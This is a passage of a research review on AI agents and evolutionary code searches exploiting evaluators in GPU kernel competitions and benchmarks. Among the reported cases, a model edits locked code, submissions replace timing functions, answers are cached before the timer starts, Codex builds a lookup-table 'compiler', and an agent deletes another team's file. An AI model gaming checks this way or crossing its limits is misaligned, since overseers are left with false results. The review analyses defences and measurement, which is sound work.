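The second failure occurred in a longer run of 1,500 iterations. This time, the evolve block contained only the formula for scoring tokens. The function that picked the top k was outside the markers, as noted in a comment in the file.

At iteration 1073, the best program scored 90.7 while dropping 83% of the cache, close to the 91.2 scored by the team's best policy. At iteration 1264, a program that scored 95.6 replaced it. The language model had rewritten the locked function and again left out `[-k:]`.

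OpenEvolve had allowed edits outside the evolve block because it treated the block's markers as ordinary comments. A model proposes an edit by giving the text to find in the program and the text to replace it with. OpenEvolve applied the edit without checking whether the text to be replaced was inside the block.

It's unclear whether the model knew that the function was off limits. It received the whole program, including the comment, but OpenEvolve's default prompt is a request to improve the program and doesn't mention the markers. Elsewhere in the paper, Poudel and colleagues write that they did ask the model for changes to the evolve block. If so, the model disregarded an instruction, but the two descriptions are hard to reconcile.

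In the same run, the model also cut a locked data structure from 22 fields to five. The paper reports no gain in score from this edit, which suggests that the markers had little effect on the model's edits in general.

Either of two safeguards would have stopped the exploit. OpenEvolve could have rejected the edit, which the researchers estimate would take about ten lines of code, or the evaluator could have checked the number of tokens kept, as it did after the first failure was fixed. That check can't have been working in this run, because it would have rejected a policy that kept every token. In a simpler design, candidates would return only their token scores and the evaluator would pick the top k itself, so no important rule would depend on code in the candidate's file.

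Poudel and colleagues report the program from iteration 1073 as the result of this run. They planned three such runs, but the other two stalled, so they can't tell whether that program was a lucky find. The two exploits don't cast doubt on the policy they recommend, because it came from a separate, much shorter run that started at about 91.2 and gained only about 0.2.

### How an exploit takes over a run

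With the settings that Ishibashi and colleagues took from OpenEvolve for their experiments, an exploit's inflated score can quickly dominate the choice of parents. The settings specify five islands with up to five programs each, and 70% of the time the parent comes from the top 20% by score. If this rule applies within each island, the top 20% is a single program, so an exploit with an enormous score would be the parent of about seven in ten new programs there. Programs that inherit the exploit would soon replace those without it.

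The pipeline copies the top-scoring programs to neighbouring islands after every 50 programs. The islands form a ring, so if copies go in both directions, each island is at most two steps from any other. An exploit could then reach every island after about 100 more programs, and the runs in these experiments produced several hundred.

An exploit can also spread through the objects that Georgiev and colleagues' search programs find. Each new program starts from the best object found so far and tries to improve it. If that object is invalid but has a high score, even a program that doesn't itself exploit the evaluator will start from it. Removing the exploit therefore requires deleting both the object and the program that produced it.

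Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured such a takeover in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They ran OpenEvolve and two related systems, EvoX and AdaEvolve, 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. One task was to schedule 300 transactions so that they finish quickly, but the evaluator didn't check that a schedule contained all 300.

In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates received the score it produced. AdaEvolve's best program placed only three of the 300 transactions, yet it appeared to be 5.06 times as good as the best of many programs that the same language model had written independently, without evolution. When the researchers counted only complete schedules, AdaEvolve's ratio fell to 1.02 and OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because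 its winning programs had placed every transaction.

The exploit filled the whole upper part of the archive in only three of the 120 runs on this task. Oved and colleagues excluded these runs from the corrected comparison. The exclusion slightly overstates the evolutionary systems' performance, because those runs produced little of use.

The researchers made the correction by going through each run in order and re-running a candidate only if its score would beat the best valid score so far. This meant re-running about six candidates per run instead of 200. Recording how many transactions each candidate placed would have made these re-runs unnecessary.

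Another exploit occurred in a task to plan cheap data transfers across a network. As with the redefined list, candidates supplied part of their own measurement, because they submitted data about the network along with their plans and the evaluator used these data to calculate the cost. If a link really costs 10 cents per gigabyte but the submitted data put it at 1 cent, the evaluator uses the 1-cent price. Re-running the program would not have caught the error, since the evaluator would use the same false price each time. Only comparing the submitted data with the real network would expose it.

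### Vesper's check before selection

Vesper is designed to keep exploits out of the pool of parents. After the evaluator scores a candidate, a second coding agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Candidates that fail are excluded.

Ishibashi and colleagues tested the check on the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square. They ran every setting twice with the same token budget, and in some runs the agent could also consult a database of earlier attempts. For the stronger of their two models, gpt-5.2-codex, the table shows the average numbers of programs and rejections and the best score from either run.

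| Database | Check | Programs | Rejected | Highest recorded score | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63110 |
| No | On | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| Yes | Off | 742 | none | over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| No | Off | 452 | none | over 10 billion | 2.63599 |

A score of 10 billion is impossible. The circles can't cover more area than the square, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all 26 circles are the same size. This limits the sum to √(26/π), or about 2.88. The researchers removed scores above 3 from the unchecked runs afterwards, but a one-line check in the evaluator could have rejected them during the runs.

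The check kept impossible scores out of the results. Ishibashi and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that it also improved the search with gpt-5.2-codex. The best valid score was the same with and without the check in runs that had no database, and lower with the check in runs that had one. Reviewing candidates used up tokens, so the checked runs produced about a quarter fewer programs.

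The unchecked runs found very good packings despite the exploits, perhaps because the exploits did less damage than the researchers feared. But the packings could also have come before the exploits, or from the other run in each pair, so the table can't show how much of the search was lost.

With the weaker model, gpt-5.1-codex-mini, the check rejected nothing, so it only used up tokens. The highest scores were valid even without it, and the best scores were slightly lower with it on. The researchers conclude that stronger models exploit evaluators more often, but two models on one problem are weak evidence of a general trend. They also don't report how many of the rejected programs were legitimate.

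This problem may not need a language model's judgement, because an ordinary program can check all 325 pairs of circles for overlaps and confirm that every circle lies inside the square. The program would have to run where Vesper's agents can't edit it. Oved and colleagues used a circle-packing task whose evaluator validated each packing, and they list no exploits for that task.

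## Kernel competitions and rebuilt benchmarks

AlphaEvolve's users usually write an evaluator for one problem and find its flaws on their own. In a public competition, thousands of submissions go to the same evaluator, whose code anyone can read. *KernelBot* describes an open-source platform for such competitions, in which participants try to write the fastest GPU code for a task. The platform publishes every submission once the competition ends.

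### Exploits in the AMD competitions

In 2026, people and coding agents sent 182,798 submissions to three KernelBot competitions on AMD hardware over 32 days. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues report in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat* that some submissions got past the evaluator, with exploits that included manipulating timers and reporting physically impossible speeds.

In an outside audit, *GPU MODE Home Challenge Evaluator Audit*, josusanmartin (2026) examined competitions run by GPU MODE, the programming community behind KernelBot. The evaluator loaded its checking function and then loaded the submission into the same Python process, so a submission could replace the checking function before the evaluator used it.

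The auditor got submissions of this kind accepted on 11 leaderboards. Three of these leaderboards were for AMD's MI355X processor and were probably the competitions that Baslak and colleagues monitored. On one, the fake entry recorded 4.4 microseconds, while the fastest entry that clearly did the computation took 81.8.

On leaderboards for Nvidia GPUs, two other users had recorded times of 0.001 microseconds. One was for a matrix multiplication that takes about 172 billion operations, and finishing it that quickly would require over 170,000 times the peak speed of an H100. josusanmartin suspects that the submission replaced the function that reports elapsed time. The other user's file had a name beginning with "poc", for "proof of concept", so its author was probably testing the evaluator rather than trying to win.

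Some entrants may have been competing for prize money. AMD's *New GPU MODE Virtual Hackathon* (2026) announced a contest on the same MI355X processor with a $1.1 million prize pool.

### KernelGuard

Baslak and colleagues responded with KernelGuard, which has three defences. Fixed rules, initially written by experts, search a submission's code for known exploits. A second check compares the submission's recorded time with a lower bound set by the hardware. A language model with access to tools also inspects the code, and its most confident findings become new fixed rules. Rules cost much less to run than a language model, which matters with about 5,700 submissions a day.

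The share of submissions that exploited the evaluator fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) after the team added KernelGuard.

Both figures leave out undetected exploits. If the team identified 90% of the earlier exploits, the true rate at that time was 3.83%. For that rate to have stayed the same, the share they identified must have fallen to under 10%. A drop that large seems unlikely, so exploitation probably did decline, but perhaps by much less than the reported figures fell. For example, if the team identified only 30% of the later exploits, the true later rate was 1.2%.

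The participants may also have changed. An agent can submit hundreds of versions of the same idea, so a few accounts could have produced many of the 4,889 exploits, and the rate would have dropped when they stopped submitting. No similar competition without KernelGuard was available for comparison.

Participants can also test their code against the detector. *KernelGuard* is free to download and checks a submission with one command, so an agent could keep rewriting an exploit until no rule matched. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Ascend AI processors, publishes the principles behind its defences but not the details of what triggers them. However, secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check results. They could find the errors in GenProg's and Sakana's results only because both teams had released their material.

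### The saved eigenvectors

In July 2026, an entry in another GPU MODE competition took first place with an average time of 1.203 milliseconds, compared with 7.100 milliseconds for second place. Twinkle, the AI agent that wrote the entry for a human participant, explains how it worked in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*.

The task was to find the eigenvectors of symmetric matrices (the directions that each matrix only stretches) and their eigenvalues (the amounts by which it stretches them). The evaluator ran each submission once to check its answers, then timed it on the same matrices. On the untimed run, Twinkle's program did the calculation and saved each answer under a fingerprint made from the shape of the input and 256 of its numbers. On the timed runs, it looked up the fingerprint and returned the saved answer.

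Every answer from Twinkle's faster entry passed the evaluator's checks, but the entry had computed and saved those answers before the timer started. Twinkle's best version without saved answers took 29.9 milliseconds, about 25 times as long. The competition's ranking no longer includes the faster entry.

Twinkle had spent days on real improvements before reading the evaluator closely and trying this exploit, so it was deliberate. The exploit saved results under a fingerprint of the input's contents, while CUDA-L1's programs saved them under the input's memory address. Moving the input to a new address defeats only the CUDA-L1 version. Twinkle recommends using a new matrix for every timed call.

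### Calculating the shortest possible time

A lower bound on running time can expose an exploit that nobody has seen before. Every kernel has to do its arithmetic and move its data, and the hardware limits the speed of both:

minimum time = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / memory bandwidth).

The formula takes the larger of the two because a GPU can calculate and move data at the same time. Arithmetic usually sets the limit for a large matrix multiplication, while data movement sets it for ReLU.

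KernelBench's ReLU task has 4096 × 393,216 inputs, or about 1.61 billion numbers. Each takes four bytes, so the input occupies 6.44 gigabytes. A kernel that reads it once and writes an output of the same size moves 12.88 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 can move at most 4.8 terabytes a second, so the minimum is

12.88 / 4,800 = 0.00268 seconds, or 2.68 milliseconds.

This is enough to reject GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which returned its input unchanged, without reading its code. When the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged the ReLU task, PyTorch took 6.97 milliseconds on an H100, which has slower memory than an H200. Even if PyTorch took that long on an H200, a kernel that actually computed ReLU could be at most 2.6 times as fast, but GPT-5.5's recorded speedup was 374x.

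The bound can also be too high if it is calculated from the reference program, because it then includes any unnecessary work the reference does. In KernelBench's diagonal-matrix task, the reference's full multiplication takes an H100 at least 0.138 milliseconds. A kernel that scales the rows directly needs at least 0.04 milliseconds, the time it takes to move 134 megabytes of data, so it could beat the supposed minimum without cheating.

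More often, an exploit is slow enough to pass a check against the minimum time needed to read and write the data. The largest inputs in Twinkle's competition were batches of 640 matrices, each 512 by 512. Reading such a batch and writing its eigenvectors takes at least 0.17 milliseconds on the competition's B200 GPU, and the entry with the saved answers averaged about seven times that. A bound based on arithmetic would be higher, but it is hard to prove how much arithmetic the best possible method needs.

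### SOL-ExecBench

Nvidia published a benchmark in March 2026 that builds the lower bound into the score. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, took its 235 tasks from 124 AI models. A correct kernel's score is

S = (B − M) / ((T − M) + (B − M)),

where T is the kernel's time, B is the time of a strong baseline and M is the calculated minimum. If M is 50 microseconds and B is 100, a kernel that takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that takes 50 scores 1. A time below the minimum leads to an inspection, because either the bound is wrong or the kernel has avoided some of the work.

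An exploit therefore can't get the enormous scores that dominated some evolutionary searches, but it can still outrank every legitimate kernel with a recorded time just above the minimum.

To create the baselines, the team ran a new group of agents on each task in every round and showed them the valid solutions from earlier rounds. The checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

| Exploit | Submissions | Countermeasure |
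|---|---|---|
| Calculates with less precise numbers than the task specifies | 259 | Stricter tolerances |
| Replaces a timing function | 134 | Check that the timing functions are still at their original memory addresses |
| Works in a GPU stream that the timer doesn't cover | 100 | Prohibit extra streams |
| Saves the output and returns it during timing | 67 | Copy inputs to new addresses and have a language model read the code |
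| Works in background tasks, or skips the calculation after the first check | 29 | Count threads, repeat the correctness test with new inputs and have a language model read the code |

Calculating in lower precision is the most common type and also the most debatable. Lin and colleagues allow it if the kernel's inputs and outputs have the right format and its results meet a tight tolerance. Without the 259 lower-precision cases, the share of rejected submissions would be about 8%.

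In another exploit, a submission recorded a CUDA graph on one stream but ran its kernel on a different one, so the graph was empty. The kernel ran once, during the recording, and left the right answer in the output memory. Each timed replay then did nothing, and the answer was still there. The exploit may have begun as a bug, since forgetting to pass the right stream to the kernel would produce the same result.

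One countermeasure, prohibiting extra streams, also rules out some legitimate optimisations. Another, copying inputs to new addresses, wouldn't stop a program like Twinkle's, which recognises inputs by their contents, so catching it would depend on the language model that reads the code. Some agents submitted machine code disguised as text, which the model can't easily inspect. People review any kernel before it becomes a new baseline, but Lin and colleagues don't estimate how many exploits the automatic checks miss.

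Such checks have since become common in kernel-writing pipelines, though not universal. *CompoundingKernel* (November 2026) listed anti-cheating measures for many of the systems it compared, but found none stated for others, including AlphaEvolve. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a simple defence against the flaw in the AI CUDA Engineer's evaluator. Its harness keeps the reference's output in memory until the correctness check is over, so PyTorch can't give that memory to the candidate, but this doesn't protect answers left in intermediate arrays.

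### A fairer baseline and hidden tests

KernelBench has had two major repairs. In v0.1, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged tasks that had finished in microseconds, because the overhead of starting a kernel could make up most of the measured time. The ReLU task now takes about 530 times as long. The lab also fixed tasks whose steps cancelled each other out, and added an optional function that draws test inputs from several distributions.

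The second repair, KernelBench-Verified, came in July 2026. Zhang and colleagues found and excluded three Level 2 tasks whose correct output is always zero. GPT-5.5 had exploited this in all three by returning zeros, for speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. Including these tasks would have raised its Level 2 average from 0.85x to about 0.98x, even with a geometric mean.

Their two main changes cut GPT-5.5's overall average from 1.43x to 0.88x. They let PyTorch use TF32, a fast but slightly less precise setting for matrix operations that the old baseline lacked. They also tested each kernel on the original inputs and on those inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and -1. To separate the effects, they scored the kernels with each change alone and with both.

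On Level 2, where many tasks contain a matrix multiplication, the new baseline alone cut the average speedup from 1.67x to 0.88x, and adding the hidden tests lowered it only to 0.85x. On Level 1, the hidden tests alone cut it from 1.37x to 1.17x, and adding the new baseline lowered it to 0.90x. On a logarithmic scale, the hidden tests account for about 38% of the drop on Level 1 and 5% on Level 2. Shortcuts are easiest on simple operations like ReLU, which TF32 doesn't speed up.

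The hidden tests changed results on 35 of the 250 tasks, including six that the new baseline also affected. A task counts if a kernel from any of the seven models passed the old test and failed a new one, so this is not a cheating rate for any one model. Some failures were ordinary bugs. For example, one GPT-5.5 kernel calculated variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers magnifies rounding errors, and the kernel failed when the inputs were three times as large.

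GPT-5.5 can beat PyTorch despite its 0.88x average. When the researchers switched to BF16, a 16-bit number format in which PyTorch uses the fast matrix hardware by default, GPT-5.5's average speedup over PyTorch on Level 2 was 1.63x.

After both changes, 453 kernels were still faster than PyTorch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each read all of them and agreed on flagging six. Zhang and colleagues judged two of the six to be legitimate and four (0.9% of the 453) to be exploits. This probably undercounts the faulty kernels, since Claude alone flagged eight others that used incorrect algebra but passed because their errors were within the tolerance.

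One of the four supposed exploits looks legitimate for ordinary inputs. The task is to calculate running products along rows of 32,768 numbers. When the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the product soon becomes too small to represent and turns into zero. GPT-5.5's kernel then stops and leaves the rest of the row as zeros. This is correct as long as the remaining inputs are finite, because the kernel stops only when the product is exactly zero, and zero times any finite number is zero. Claude objected that the kernel would give wrong answers for larger inputs, but that would happen only if an infinity or an invalid value came later in the row. The 4.3x speedup depends on the test data, because with larger numbers the kernel might never stop early.

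Another of the four, a loss-function kernel written by Kimi K2.6, was plainly wrong because it matched predictions with the wrong labels. The output was an average over about a billion pairs, and with random data the mix-up barely changed it. None of the hidden tests could catch the error, because they changed the size and sign of the numbers but left them random.

### Automatic repair

People found and fixed most of these flaws. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tried to automate both steps in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*.

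They first measured the problem in 1,968 tasks from five collections in which an agent works through a computer's command line. They told three models to pass each task's tests without doing the task, and didn't show them the tests. At least one attempt succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). In one of these, the agent was supposed to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes, but it replaced the program that reports screen sizes with one that printed the expected text. Because the models were told to exploit the tests, the 16% doesn't measure how often they would do so without being told.

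The repair method uses three roles:

1. A hacker tries to get a high score without doing the task.
2. A fixer changes the evaluator to block the successful exploit.
3. A solver does the task honestly. If the changed evaluator rejects its solution, the system discards the change.

The hacker can read the evaluator's code, and tasks that share an evaluator also share repairs. Gemini 3 Flash was both the hacker and the fixer. Zhong and colleagues tested the result with attacks by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, some based on published exploits and others devised without hints. On KernelBench, an attack counted as successful if it recorded a speedup of at least 12x.

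| KernelBench evaluator | Published exploits that succeeded | Unaided attacks that succeeded | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Repaired, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Repaired, with two defences relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The loop's final evaluator blocked every attack, but only because it rejected every submission. To save time, the researchers had used KernelBench's reference program as the solver. That program never called the standard PyTorch function for loading custom kernels, so the loop did not detect that a repair had blocked the function. The researchers then showed a model the rejected honest solutions and had it relax the defences that had rejected them.

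The zeros in the last row are limited evidence that the evaluator is secure. Zhong and colleagues generated the attacks once and ran the same kernels against every version of the evaluator, so the attacker could not adapt to the repairs. The loop's own hacker, which could read the code, was still finding new exploits when the run ended.

One of the hacker's exploits would get past a lower bound on the candidate's running time, because the candidate's own time could be accurate. The exploit raised the speedup by slowing down the reference program. It found the reference in memory and made it do useless matrix multiplications before each timed run, for a recorded speedup of 93,862x. SOL-ExecBench's evaluator measures the reference separately, which should block this attack.

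The repairs were much less effective on 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, one of the command-line collections, where each task has its own tests. The success rate of published exploits fell from 50% to 39%, and that of unaided attacks from 39% to 17%. With three unaided attempts per task, Gemini 3.1 Pro still exploited about 30% of the tasks. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. One new test compared the solution's calculations with a reference and rejected some valid alternatives.

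Some tasks can't be repaired by changing the tests. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. The tests run inside a container without access to the underlying disk, so they can't distinguish a securely erased file from one the agent only deleted.

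## Experiments on selection pressure and model tendencies

A candidate that exploits a flaw in an evaluator could be a rare accident that the search happened to keep, or it could come from a model that readily tailors its output to the test. In many documented cases it is unclear which happened, but several experiments from 2026 help distinguish the two.

### Many attempts at a rare exploit

Suppose each candidate exploits a flaw with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none of N candidates does so is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one exploit is

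1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each candidate program independently has a 0.001 probability of exploiting the evaluator, the probability that at least one does is about 4% for 40 candidates, the number the AI CUDA Engineer tried per operation, and 63% for 1,000. Someone who read 40 of the 1,000 programs at random would probably find no exploits.

A search that reports its highest score will usually report an exploit if there is one. If legitimate kernels reach speedups of at most 2x and 0.1% of candidates use an exploit that scores 100x, 63% of 1,000-candidate searches end with a false result. Exploits with a small advantage matter less, because one that scores 1.3x ranks below a legitimate kernel that reaches 1.5x.

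Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution or Illusion?* that only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the transaction-scheduling exploit, a program that skipped 297 of the 300 transactions. Studies of such systems usually make one to three runs. One run would have had a 5% chance of finding the exploit, and three runs about 15%. Each run had 200 candidates, so if every candidate had the same chance of being the exploit, that chance was about 1 in 3,900.

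Across all 40 runs, AdaEvolve's best score was 21,277, while EvoX's was a legitimate 4,386. The exploit probably also decided the ranking for single runs, where AdaEvolve led with an average of 4,766. If both exploiting runs scored about 21,277, its other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, less than either rival's average.

### When a model has seen a cheat

The formula assumes that p is the same for every candidate and that candidates don't influence each other. Evolutionary search breaks both assumptions because it shows the model earlier high-scoring programs.

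Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, measured how much seeing teammates cheat affects whether agents cheat. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, which ran on six frontier models and could see their teammates' submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there were any submissions to see. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

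Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with no submissions to look at, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

In an evolutionary search, the formula can therefore give a fair estimate of the chance of a first exploit but badly underestimate how many will follow. An agent that copies an accepted cheat may have concluded that the shortcut is allowed, but that doesn't explain why agents copy rejected cheats.

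Neither selection nor an example from a teammate can explain the 33%, but telling agents that passing the visible tests is enough may have encouraged some of them to treat the tests as the whole task.

### Kernels that recognised the test

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) looked for exploitation in much shorter searches. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote kernels for an Apple GPU on 22 tasks, 10 in scientific computing and 12 in cryptography. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model revised a kernel, and the pipeline kept whichever version scored higher.

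Most tasks scored the kernel on three configurations, such as three input sizes. The evaluator measured the kernel's speed on each as a fraction of the hardware's limit, and the score was the geometric mean of these fractions. If any output was wrong, the score was zero. After the search, the evaluator ran the final kernel on one more configuration, which had been held out of the feedback.

Of 65 completed searches, 53 improved the measured speed by at least 5%. On the held-out configuration, the kernels from 16 of those 53 searches (30%) were less than 5% faster than the starting version or gave wrong output.

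Many of these kernels detected which configuration they were running on. One cryptographic task multiplies several functions together, and all its measured configurations had two. Opus 4.7 added a fast path that ran only when there were two functions (`if (d == 2u)`) and described it as being for "the benchmark case". The kernel ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting version on the measured configurations, but 0.90 times as fast on the held-out one, which had three functions.

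Gallego sorts the failures into four types:

| Type | Example | Measured speedup | Held-out speedup | Kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunes the measured cases and leaves the rest slow | GPT-5.5's Fourier transform has a fast path for particular sizes | 2.95x | 0.23x | 9 |
| Gives wrong output in cases the search never ran | Gemini's kernel has a wrong constant in its code for a second number system | 36.5x | Wrong output | 2 |
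| Has a branch for the held-out case, which the task description disclosed | Gemini's hashing kernel has a fast path for the hash function named in the description | 10.4x | 15.7x | 4 |
| Uses a method that suits only the measured data | Gemini's kernel for sorting points into buckets is slow when a few buckets get most of the points | 6.87x | 1.02x | 3 |

The four kernels written for a disclosed case passed the held-out test, so they aren't among the 16 failures. The other three types account for 14 of them. Gallego classifies the remaining two as benign because the held-out configuration was already running close to the hardware's limit.

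Some of the failures are mild. Seven of the nine kernels tuned to the measured cases ran the held-out configuration at between 0.88 and 1.01 times the original speed. The task descriptions required kernels to handle any configuration, and a slower but correct general branch meets that requirement. Someone who mostly uses the measured sizes might accept a 10% loss elsewhere for an eightfold gain on those sizes. The two kernels that produced wrong output are much worse. One of them had code for problems with 8, 16 or 32 dimensions and sent everything else to the 32-dimension version, so it failed on the held-out case, which had 24 dimensions.

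One large slowdown looks like an ordinary oversight. Opus 4.7 rewrote a multiplication routine that each thread used three times in the measured configurations and 15 times in the held-out one. With 15 copies, the threads ran out of fast storage, and the kernel ran at 0.34 times its original speed. Opus never mentioned the held-out configuration in its recorded reasoning.

Language models graded the failures from the code and logs. Another grader that hadn't seen the original grades agreed with them on 15 of 21 cases, and agreed on whether the case was benign in 18 of 21.

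### Was selection responsible?

Gallego concludes that "selection pressure alone produces the gaming". The experiment doesn't establish this, because every search used selection.

There are also reasons to doubt that the failures were accidents. An accident with a 0.1% chance per candidate would turn up in only 1.5% of searches with 15 rounds. But 14 of the 53 successful searches (26%) had failures that weren't benign, which would require a chance of about 2% per candidate. The models also knew what the evaluator measured, since the prompt gave the scoring formula and the feedback listed the result for each measured configuration. GPT-5.5 wrote that one kernel would return early for size 256 because "the benchmark sizes are already known".

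The models must have written the branches for disclosed configurations because the task description named those configurations. Selection can't explain these branches, because the search never ran them and so they couldn't raise the score.

Gallego tested this by running all three models on the three affected tasks again, with and without the disclosure. All four branches written for a disclosed configuration disappeared when the description no longer named that configuration. One new branch appeared, for a hash width that GPT-5.5 could have known from a public standard. The disclosure had little effect on the pass rate, which was seven of nine with it and eight of nine without.

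On one task, GPT-5.5's held-out speedup fell from 2.31x to 0.68x after the change, while Gemini's rose from 0.54x to 2.17x and Opus went from wrong output to a 2.29x speedup. Gallego takes GPT-5.5's drop as proof that the disclosure had hidden a failure, but with one run per condition, all three changes could be due to chance.

Gallego also repeated three of Opus's searches. One again produced a general kernel. In another, Opus specialised the code in a different way but lost almost exactly as much speed on the held-out configuration as before. The third found no improvement. Gallego attributes the repeated slowdown to the task and the selection pressure, but the model and the prompt were also unchanged.

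A control could have the same model write 15 revisions, with the pipeline randomly keeping the old or new version after each one. If tuned branches were just as common, selection would not be needed to produce them. Another control could keep selection but hide which configurations the evaluator measured.

The paper's mathematical result doesn't depend on what the model intended. Suppose the evaluator draws N configurations at random, scores span a range B, and the pipeline receives k bits of feedback during the search. With probability at least 1 − β, the final candidate's true average score is no more than r below its measured score, where

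r = B √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N).

With ten rounds, one yes-or-no answer per round, three configurations and β = 0.05, r is 1.33B, which is more than the whole range, so the measured score provides no guarantee. Reducing r to 0.1B takes about 530 configurations. The real searches returned much more than one bit per round, which weakens the guarantee further. The formula gives the largest error that the evidence can't rule out, so the actual error may be smaller.

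### Public and private scores

Weco AI, the company behind AIDE², tried to measure exploitation by scoring each program twice. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes two such studies. In the earlier one, a search chose candidates from a tree over 100 steps, with access to each candidate's public score but not its private score.

For 43 GPU kernel tasks, the public score was the kernel's speedup when run alone, and the private score was the training speed of a whole network that used it. For ten algorithm problems, such as packing and scheduling, the public score came from a few test cases and the private score from the full set. A result counted as hacking if it improved the public score but not the private one. The hacking rate is the percentage of such results.

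| Model | Hacking rate, kernels | Hacking rate, algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

The models rank in opposite order in the two columns, so the table doesn't show that any of them is generally more inclined to exploit evaluators. The algorithm figures are also noisy, with a margin of ±19 percentage points for Gemini.

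This definition counts many legitimate kernels as hacking. If an operation takes up 1% of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 0.5%, and slight overhead elsewhere can cancel the gain. The public score would still be a poor measure of useful speed, but the model would have completed the public task as specified.

After ten steps, the share of kernel tasks with a public gain was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a private gain, and after 100 steps it was 57.8 points higher. Selection for exploits would widen the gap in this way, but so would an honest search that keeps finding kernels that are fast only when run alone.

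Zhao and colleagues also had the models review their own search histories for signs of hacking. Doing this after a random 15% of steps reduced the average hacking rate on kernels from 78.5% to 61.5%, but doing it after 10% or 20% of steps didn't reduce it. There is no obvious reason why 15% would work better than 10% or 20%, so the drop may be due to chance.

### Searches with little or no selection

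The main *SpecBench* study comes closer to having a control. Coding agents worked on 30 projects, ranging from a small parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, but the tests that combined those features were hidden. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden tests.

The experiments compared three ways of running the search. AIDE expands the highest-scoring program in a tree. Autoresearch keeps the best program in a single chain of revisions. Linear revises the latest program each time and returns the last one, whatever its score. It therefore doesn't select between programs, although its agents can still run the visible tests as they work.

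Removing selection did not reliably shrink the gap. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a gap of 43 to 48 points with all three methods. OpenAI's Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch but got its best hidden-test results with AIDE, which also uses selection. OpenCode, an open-source agent, had its largest gap with AIDE.

The gap between visible and hidden test scores is too broad a measure of exploitation. A C compiler that Claude had written for a separate project passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, although nobody had optimised it for either set. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs. Weaker models had larger gaps overall, but they also had more trouble making features work together, so the larger gaps don't show that they tailored their code to the tests more often.

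Deliberate exploits were rare, but one clearly shows the combined effect of model and selection. In an AIDE run on the compiler task, Codex first wrote a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later compiled the visible test programs with GCC, an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Codex can't have built the table by accident, and AIDE then chose the lookup program over the real compiler because it had the higher score.

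The 8,000 scheduling programs that Oved and colleagues collected without evolution provide another control. Their scores suggest that none used the exploit, whereas AdaEvolve found it twice in 40 runs that produced the same number of programs. If a batch of 8,000 contains two discoveries on average, it will contain none about 14% of the time, so the comparison is only weak evidence that evolution made the exploit easier to find.

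### Different models on the same scenarios

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, compares models by the share of runs in which their agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged across 25 scenarios. It counts every run instead of keeping only the best, so selection between runs can't affect the result.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals in New Gray* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen had rates of 8.0% and 18.6%, so models from one company can differ widely. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

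Every model faced the same scenarios, and chance is very unlikely to produce a range this wide, so the models must differ in what they tend to do, at least on these tasks. The rates also include behavior other than evaluator exploitation. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was using. That counts as cheating because the agent crossed a boundary, even if no score was wrong.

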